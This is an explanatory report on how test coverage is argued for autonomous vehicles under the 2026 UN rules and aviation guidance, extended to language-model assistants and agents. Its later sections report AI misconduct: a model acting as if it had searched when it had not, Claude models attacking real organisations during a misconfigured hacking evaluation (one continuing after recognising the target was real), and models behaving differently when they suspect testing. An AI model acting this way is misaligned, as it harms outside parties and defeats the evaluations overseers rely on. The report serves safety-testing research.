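In many countries, the shuttle's developers can't sell it until an approval authority accepts their evidence that they have tested it enough. New UN rules will require that evidence to include a coverage metric and a target, but the developers choose both.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems. They apply to any vehicle that can perform the whole driving task within its ODD, including one that hands control back to a human at the edge of that domain.

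The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. The law firm Bennett Jones explains the difference on Mondaq. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for countries such as the US, Canada and China, and has no legal force in any country until that country writes it into law.

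R185 is due to be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the formal notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

Both texts require a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The meeting record is in *ADS* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum.

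### What the safety case must contain

Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs of R185 in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

| Paragraph of R185 | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | Describe how the developers select scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including those in which the system must begin a fallback response |
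| 7.3.2.16(a) | State the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | Provide tests with reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including conditions at and beyond the limits of the ODD |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Show that simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case |

The scenarios must also include nominal situations, critical situations in which the vehicle has to act promptly to avoid or soften a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor. The shuttle's table describes only the outside world, so its developers would have to extend it. A seventh attribute for the state of the vehicle (working, one camera failed, one computer failed) would triple the number of cells to 8,640 but raise the number of pairs only from 219 to 288.

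An annex allows developers to measure coverage of the scenarios they put into the tests and of the driving abilities that the vehicle demonstrates. The two measures can differ. For example, a test might have a cyclist cross a junction so that the shuttle has to give way, but the shuttle stops early because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The scenario counts as covered, although the shuttle never gave way to the cyclist. Alexander and colleagues made a similar distinction between what the map contains and what the vehicle meets.

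Foretellix claims that under R185 "miles driven is not evidence", but none of the paragraphs it quotes excludes mileage, and road testing is one of the three kinds of test the rules require. It also calls R185 the first regulation to require proof of ODD coverage. That is doubtful, because the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already published an interpretation of the EU's own rules in 2024, with an appendix on scenario generation and coverage.

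### Adding up simulation, track and road

The requirement for combined coverage lets developers use one kind of test to fill the gaps left by another. This makes sense for dangerous situations, which nobody should stage with real cyclists, but it also lets them fill nearly every gap with simulation. Suppose the shuttle's developers run all 20 tests of the pairwise array in a simulator and then do their track and road tests in summer. Their combined pairwise coverage is 100%, but the 19 pairs that include snow, about 9% of the total, have been tested only in the simulator.

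The authority therefore needs to know what the simulator can reproduce. A UNECE amendment proposal (2026) for GTR 26 would require manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools. If the shuttle's simulator can't model falling snow in front of a camera, an assessor has good reason to reject those 19 pairs, whatever the combined figure is.

Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. Under the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of R185, the test scenarios depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors may test in simulation, within the limits of the tools.

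These tests are better at catching false results than at finding conditions the developers left out. An assessor who picks scenarios from the developers' list will not test low sun if it isn't on the list. The number of tests also limits what they can show. If an assessor repeats 30 randomly chosen simulation runs and gets the developers' result every time, up to about 10% of the reported results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

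Official guidance on how to read the rules may arrive after they take effect. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party that drafted the rules sent the guidance to the forum in September 2026 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. The draft covers how to define an ODD and structure a safety case, but by its own terms it can't introduce new obligations, so it is unlikely to set a binding coverage threshold. It does define thresholds for which in-service events are serious enough for manufacturers to report.

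Under a proposed passage in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine the human benchmark, which is what a competent and careful driver would achieve. No approach would be presumed better than another.

### What EASA asks of aviation

EASA goes into more detail about data. Its concept paper addresses systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. It sets objectives for each stage of building a machine-learning component and gives "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept as evidence. Stefani and colleagues describe the objectives that concern coverage.

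| Objective | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write down the quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness |
| DM-07 | Show that the data meet them. The methods include statistical tests of whether the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and checks that the data sets are independent |
| DM-08 | Verify the data, including whether the test set covers the whole ODD as completely and representatively as necessary |
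| LM-16 | Confirm, after training, that verification of the model is complete. Stefani and colleagues link this to pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters |

EASA's objectives apply to both training data and tests, whereas the paragraphs of R185 that Foretellix quotes concern only test scenarios. This difference matters most for end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions. According to a status update on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, governments and industry generally think R185 can be applied to such systems, but Japan lists training data and retraining among the topics under discussion.

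Developers can interpret EASA's objectives in ways that require very different amounts of work. For the vertical collision-avoidance system, the three variables that Stefani and colleagues kept after their simplifications have 100, 32 and 60 bins, which make 11,120 pairs of bins but 192,000 cells (combinations of one bin from each variable). A developer who reads LM-16 as a requirement for pairwise coverage has to cover about one-seventeenth as many combinations as one who follows DLR's procedure and fills every cell.

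### The ForMuLA case study

EASA tried out parts of this approach with Collins Aerospace in ForMuLA (2023), the joint report that recommended Latin hypercube sampling. ForMuLA covers the use of formal methods, or mathematical proof, in learning assurance. Its example is a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life, meaning how long it can stay in service.

For representativeness, they took the time an aircraft spends in each flight regime and compared it with a normal distribution that the ODD prescribed. They used the chi-squared test and three others, each of which either accepts or rejects the data at a chosen significance level. According to Stefani and colleagues, the partners themselves reported several problems:

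- The tests can reject data that look like a good match for the target.
- Changing the significance level can change the verdict, and the developer then has to justify the new level.
- Small data sets with few expected examples in some bins make the chi-squared test unreliable.

The shuttle's weather data had a chi-squared total of 4.87, which passes at the usual 5% significance level but fails at 20%, where the limit falls to 4.6. The 20% level is stricter here because it rejects data on weaker evidence of a mismatch.

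The case study shows that a developer can carry out EASA's statistical checks on a real aviation problem, but the comparison covered only one simple feature and did not cover combinations of conditions, so it does not establish that the checks work for a whole ODD.

EASA has since started to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and accompanying means of compliance.

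### Three industry standards

The standards that developers use to build a safety case treat coverage in different ways.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't pick out a cyclist against low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. They set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and a validation target that would show they have met it. The target could be a distance driven without a certain kind of failure. Cell coverage helps mainly with the known group, since no list contains the unknown scenarios.

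ISO 34505 (2025) describes how to evaluate test scenarios and develop them into test cases, each with inputs, steps and expected results.

UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls for developers to argue that their testing covers the ODD and its hazards acceptably. It mostly lists topics that the argument must address, and it sets no pass/fail criteria for the vehicle's performance.

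### Who sets a number?

None of these regimes sets a minimum percentage for coverage of an ODD.

| Rules, guidance or standard | What it fixes | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| R185 and GTR 26 | The safety case must state a metric and a target | Left to the developer |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles (2022) | Parameters for traffic scenarios, and criteria for judging the safety concept | None |
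| EASA concept paper | Objectives for data and verification, with some expected methods | Left to the developer |
| ISO 21448 | Developers must set a risk criterion and validation targets | None |
| ISO 34505 | A procedure for deriving test cases | None |
| UL 4600 | Topics that the safety argument must address | None |
| DO-178C, for conventional aircraft software | Modified condition/decision coverage for the most critical programs | 100%, with gaps explained |

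DO-178C can require 100% coverage because the items to be covered can be identified from the code. Two engineers who examine the same program will find nearly the same decisions and conditions in it, but they will list different attributes for the same city.

According to their preamble on the legal database EUR-Lex, the EU rules supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An annex suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, but allows manufacturers to use other measures. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. The fleet of 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's example would need 34 years of driving day and night to reach that total, so the limit can guide a safety case before launch, but test driving can't confirm that a system meets it.

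### The case for leaving it to the developer

A single percentage would mean different things for different vehicles. Suppose one developer runs the 20 tests of the shuttle's pairwise array and reports 100% coverage of pairs. Another runs 1,000 random tests and reports 29% coverage of cells. The second developer has run 50 times as many tests, and they almost certainly include every pair and every triple. Under a rule that simply required 90% coverage, the first developer would pass and the second would fail.

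A regulator could also specify the metric, but developers would still choose the bins. Wider bins raise the score, so a fixed pass mark would favor developers who use them.

There is also no good evidence for choosing one pass mark over another. Neither the York experiments nor the studies of neuron counts and surprise scores identify a threshold. A regulator who wrote a 90% threshold into law would be guessing, and developers would then focus on the cells that are easiest to cover until they reached 90%.

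### The case against

Developers choose their own coverage targets and benefit from setting them low. R185 helps by putting the targets in the verification and validation plans, which should be written before testing. But developers can revise a plan after disappointing results, so this safeguard depends on an assessor noticing the change and objecting.

An assessor who thinks a target is too low can argue only that it isn't "reasonable". If the shuttle's developers set a target of 90% of pairs, they could leave out all 19 pairs with snow and still cover 200 of 219, or 91%. An assessor would probably reject that, since snow is in the ODD and the vehicle has never encountered it. But if the 19 missing pairs were scattered across all the attributes, coverage would still be 91% and the assessor would find it much harder to show that the target was too low.

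Mutual recognition makes this worse, because a developer can apply to the authority that interprets "reasonable" most generously, and the other countries then have to accept its approval. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. According to UNECE, the UK's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country that receives the shuttle therefore doesn't need anyone who can judge the shuttle's coverage argument.

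The objections to a fixed percentage are strong, but they don't apply to rules on what developers must count. Regulators could require every value of every attribute to appear in a real test, so that no developer could leave out snow. They could also prescribe common bins for conditions that all road vehicles share, such as rain and light, and require separate coverage figures for simulation, track and road. China may do some of this. Its representative told the UN working party that national rules would build on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions, and its mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

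The UN rules may change too, with at least two rounds of amendments expected and final drafts by January 2029, according to a request for a mandate that is also on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must report collisions and trips outside the ODD, and submit safety data every year. Regulators could use those reports to check whether vehicles with higher coverage before launch have fewer accidents afterwards, which nobody has yet established. They can make that comparison only if manufacturers calculate coverage the same way, which R185 does not require.

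## Does coverage reasoning work for language models and general agents?

Regulators can ask a vehicle's developers for a coverage metric because someone can describe where the vehicle will drive, but it is harder to describe what people will type into a chatbot. Chatbots run on language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and generate a reply to a message, or prompt. To reason about coverage, chatbot developers need the same things as the shuttle's developers: a list of conditions, how often each occurs, and cells within which the system behaves similarly.

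### A bank's assistant and a general one

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) applies the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to applications built on foundation models. Its example of an input outside the domain is a cake recipe typed into an assistant for fixing internet connections. It also warns that specifying the domain is often not trivial.

Coverage reasoning is at least possible for a narrow job. Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions, and its developers choose seven attributes.

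| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Request | balance, transfer, lost card, disputed charge, loan, anything else | 6 |
| Language | English, Spanish, a mixture | 3 |
| Wording | clear, vague, full of typing errors | 3 |
| Mood | calm, worried, angry | 3 |
| Identity check | passed, failed, not done yet | 3 |
| Point in the conversation | first message, messages 2–5, later | 3 |
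| Manipulation | none, claims to be bank staff, pastes in text with hidden instructions | 3 |

These make 6 × 3⁶ = 4,374 cells and 243 pairs of values. A set of 18 well-chosen conversations can include every pair. The bank can estimate the frequencies from its call-centre records and correct them using the assistant's logs after launch.

Older chatbots have an even better list of things to cover, because they are built from a fixed set of intents (what the customer wants), entities (details such as a date) and flows (paths through the conversation). *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes a plan to measure what percentage of these each testing technique exercises. Two engineers would count the same intents in the same chatbot, much as they would find the same decisions in aircraft software. But if a bank replaces its scripted chatbot with a language model that composes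 its own replies, there is no longer a fixed list of flows to count.

The cells are the weakest part of coverage reasoning for language models. "I didn't make this payment" and "my late father's card paid for something on Tuesday" can fall into the same cell, although only the second involves inheritance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply 99 times and a harmful one the next. The strict uniformity hypothesis therefore fails even in a cell that contains a single message. A tester can at most hope for Wiesbrock's weaker version, in which only the failure rate is uniform.

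A general assistant has no list, so almost all of its use, from tax advice to poetry, would fall under "anything else." Even a single puzzle needs its own limits. The 2024 guide cites research on a model that must work out whether a coin shows heads after a series of flips, where a longer series counts as outside the domain. A general assistant would need an attribute like series length for every kind of puzzle its users might invent.

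### Grids of prompts

Researchers have tried to impose a list anyway. According to *M³-Test* (2026), CheckList (2020) organised tests by capability and type of test. HELM (2022), a Stanford benchmark, crossed a set of uses with several measures, such as accuracy and fairness. Such a grid shows which combinations are untested, but only among the categories its designers thought of.

Later work splits the prompt itself into attributes. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, tested in-car assistants that recommend places such as restaurants. They described each request by 13 features, which cover its content (such as the type of venue), style (such as politeness) and errors (such as missing words). Testing all 11,664,000 combinations of these features would take almost two years at five seconds each.

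One language model turned each chosen combination into a sentence, the assistant replied, and another language model judged the reply. An evolutionary search then recombined the features of the requests that got the worst replies. Each run of 1,000 tests covered less than 0.01% of the combinations. Across three systems, including one that tested chatbots with malicious questions, the search exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines.

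The follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), also by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, ran over a million tests on five systems. Guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. When the researchers also rewarded the search for moving away from failures it had already found, it found fewer failures but more types of failure on all five systems.

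This agrees with Proma's drone experiment, in which targeting dangerous situations worked better than sampling situations at random. But a search can find the same failure repeatedly, so the number of failure types is a fairer measure than the total number of failures.

Pairwise coverage of prompts also depends heavily on how testers define the attributes. *M³-Test* studies models that answer questions about pictures when both the picture and the wording of the question have been altered. Suppose there are 20 possible alterations of each, covering five kinds at four strengths. If testers treat the picture's alteration as one attribute and the wording's as another, full pairwise coverage takes all 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. If they split each alteration into kind and strength, giving four attributes, 25 tests are enough for full coverage. *M³-Test* therefore judges a suite by the failures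 it exposes instead of by its coverage of the inputs.

### Finding out what people ask for

Developers with many users can work out the list from actual use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to do this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones by k-means clustering. A model then names the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad topic such as "writing assistance" to much narrower ones.

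The system found thousands of groups in one million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of conversations, and other groups covered interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49. If the bank ran such an analysis and found that 2% of its customers were asking about a dead relative's account, it could add that request to its table.

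Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned them to the right category 94% of the time. Real conversations that mix several topics are probably harder. To protect privacy, the system also discards groups with too few people or conversations. Discarding them is right for published results, but the Good-Turing estimate of unseen types depends on the types that occur once. Anthropic drops this limit when it investigates abuse, though the researchers say the method still isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

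Comparisons of existing tests with real use show large gaps. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical guidance and structured explanations. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses, including summarising and reviewing work, and found suitable benchmarks for only four.

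A benchmark can also count towards coverage of an activity while testing little of it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to a standard list of 41 work activities and found at least one benchmark for 24 of them. The other 17 are physical and managerial activities. One covered activity, "Assisting and Caring for Others", has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A bank's assistant could do well on all nine and still fail to help a customer who has just lost a card. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are rarely a good estimate of performance on related real tasks.

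Researchers can also use a model's internal representation to look for gaps in coverage. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) did this for a widely used collection of chatbot conversations, and one of the least covered concepts was that the assistant should reject inappropriate requests.

### Replaying real conversations

A random sample of real prompts reflects how often each kind of prompt occurs, without anyone having to list the kinds. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the same graders measured how often each kind occurred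 in real use.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, in cases where both methods applied.

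However, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model gave almost as good a forecast. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that replaying conversations would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it. Replaying gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its advantage was clearest where rates had changed a lot.

The largest error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. An audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But for GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Differences between the replay software and the live product explain most of the largest errors. Williams and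 colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outsiders can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When the replayed conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of cases, the public prompts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

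Replaying a representative sample of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic reply that occurs in one of every ten million. The conversations also come from people who knew what the old model could do. When a bank's assistant gains the ability to transfer money, customers and thieves will start sending messages that appear nowhere in its logs.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

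Testers learn little from one passed test about a failure that has a one-in-a-million probability. But a language model assigns probabilities to its possible replies, so testers can sometimes measure how close the model came to failing on a prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of estimating probabilities too small to sample in small models. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and both worked better than ordinary sampling.

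Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at the highest of these probabilities. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

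−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, after a transformation. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

Suppose the bank finds that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of making the assistant reveal another customer's balance, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds, and the same factor gives the later rows.

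| Prompts | −log₁₀ Q | Chance that the worst prompt causes the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

The bank could see no leak in its 1,000 tests and still forecast that a million customers would probably include one whose message triggers a data leak fairly often. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements, though. If the second measurement had been 4.5 instead of 4, the last row would be about 1 in 80.

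Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from at most 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the worst result among up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

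The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably concern very small probabilities, where such an error matters less.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of 0.05, but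 they warn that such answers might not reflect behaviour in open-ended use.

The method has two limits that matter more than its accuracy. The prompts in the small and large sets came from the same source, so the method accounts for a change in the number of prompts but not in what people ask. The longest forecast spanned about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think extrapolating to billions of prompts would mean going only slightly further, but the range from 1,000 to a billion is six orders, about twice the longest they tested.

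### When the assistant can act

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Suppose the bank gives its assistant five tools: look up a balance, block a card, transfer money, change an address and send an email. A task with ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of tools. If each tool can be allowed, forbidden or subject to a customer's approval, there are also 3⁵ = 243 sets of permissions, which makes about 2.4 billion combinations of sequence and permissions. This count leaves out the transfer amounts, the error messages and any other agent that replies to the assistant's emails.

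Testers can reduce this number as they do for the shuttle's cells. There are only 25 ordered pairs of tools, and three ten-step runs can include them all as consecutive steps. But a transfer after an address change is routine for one customer and a sign of fraud for another, so testers can tell little from the pair about whether the step was right.

An agent's list of tools is at least finite, and *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates safety tests from an agent's tool definitions and source code. The events that can occur during a run are much harder to list. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the tests that developers write for agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Many of the harness's decisions that depend on the model's output never occurred in any test. The gaps were larger where a test had to recreate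 a situation that develops during a run.

Wider test coverage can change how capable an agent appears. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes an agent benchmark with more varied sequences of tool calls than an established benchmark for airline, retail and telecom customer service. Gemini-3-flash scored 0.82–0.94 in nearly all settings of the old benchmark and 0.28–0.61 on the new one. The new tasks are also harder, so not all of the drop comes from coverage. Still, a developer who relied on the old scores would have thought the product was nearly finished.

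In July 2026, an accident exposed a condition that nobody had listed, in which a model has internet access but has been told it doesn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environments, the machines did have access, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

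- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and went on after recognising that the system was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

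Nobody varied internet access in these tests because everyone believed it was fixed. A table of conditions would not have helped unless someone had also checked that the environment matched it. Anthropic found the failure in only six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read a random 10,000 of them would have had a 64% chance of missing all six. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented them. This is the company's own account, though it is discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

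The shuttle can't injure a real cyclist in a simulator, but testing an agent can harm people outside the test if the agent isn't fully contained. Developers who extend coverage to more realistic and more dangerous tasks therefore also make testing riskier.

### When the model recognises the test

The models in these incidents acted on a belief about whether they were in a test. Tests can represent real use only if the system behaves the same way in both, and a language model that recognises a test may behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

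Adding "looks like a test" as one more attribute doesn't solve the problem for coverage reasoning. It would be true in nearly all the tests and false in nearly all real use, so testers would have very little data on conversations that don't look like tests. Suppose the bank's assistant gives harmful advice in 0.1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of the bank's tests and in 5% of real conversations, the bank measures a failure rate of 0.19%, while its customers experience 0.96%. More tests of the same kind would make the bank's estimate more precise but no closer to the rate its customers experience.

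Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable ordinary tests are. They used GPT-5.2 both to produce the conversations and to check them for signs of recognition.

| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
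| The model's reasoning states that it is being evaluated (tests of alignment only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations did much better, with all three rates within 2.6 times those in real use. The gap between the first and last rows also shows that a model may be able to recognise a test even if it doesn't mention it, so the absence of any mention in its reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't notice the test.

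Whether recognition changes behaviour is less settled. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in dangerous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more cautious, because blatantly dangerous tasks might cause both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

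Experiments that change the model's reasoning directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. Schoen and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

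The direction of the error is also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Mythos 5 is an example of the second. It reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

Developers can check for the problem even if they can't remove it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in prompts from real use. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to trick the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that tests can still represent real use when the model suspects some of them, as long as those tasks are unusual enough to raise the same suspicion in real use and make up the same proportion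 of tasks there.

### How much carries over

The case for using this reasoning is strongest where it relies on sampling. The upper limit on the failure rate after a run of passes, the Good-Turing estimate and reweighting all work on conversations as they do on traffic encounters, because none of them depends on how the system works inside. Conversations are also easier to replay than drives. A recorded conversation contains nearly everything the model received, so developers can replay it to a new model in seconds, whereas a recorded drive can't show how other road users would have reacted to a different shuttle.

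The bank can also shrink the assistant's domain by having it hand every request outside the first five types to a person. The assistant then only has to refuse requests in the "anything else" row reliably, so testers can concentrate on messages near the edge of the domain, such as a loan question that turns into a request for tax advice. For a narrow assistant that can't move money, a table of conditions, a sample of real conversations and a separate set of difficult prompts would support a reasonable claim about failures that happen once in a few thousand conversations.

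The argument against using coverage reasoning here is that the domain changes in response to the system. A shuttle that handles snow badly doesn't make snow more frequent, but people look for a chatbot's weaknesses and share what they find. Suppose one prompt in ten million makes a popular assistant give dangerous instructions, and it receives ten million prompts a day. It would fail about once a day, and a replay of last month's conversations would probably miss the failure. If the user posts the prompt online and 5,000 people copy it, failures rise overnight from about one a day to about 5,000, although the model is the same. Good-Turing estimates and extrapolations from past prompts both assume that the frequencies of prompts don't change.

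General agents add the other two problems. Their developers can't list the situations that arise during long tasks, and the model may behave differently in any test it recognises. Counting the tools, permissions and types of task that the tests include is still worthwhile, because testers can then add any that are missing. But covering all of them would not have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, or show what an agent does when it believes that nobody is testing it.
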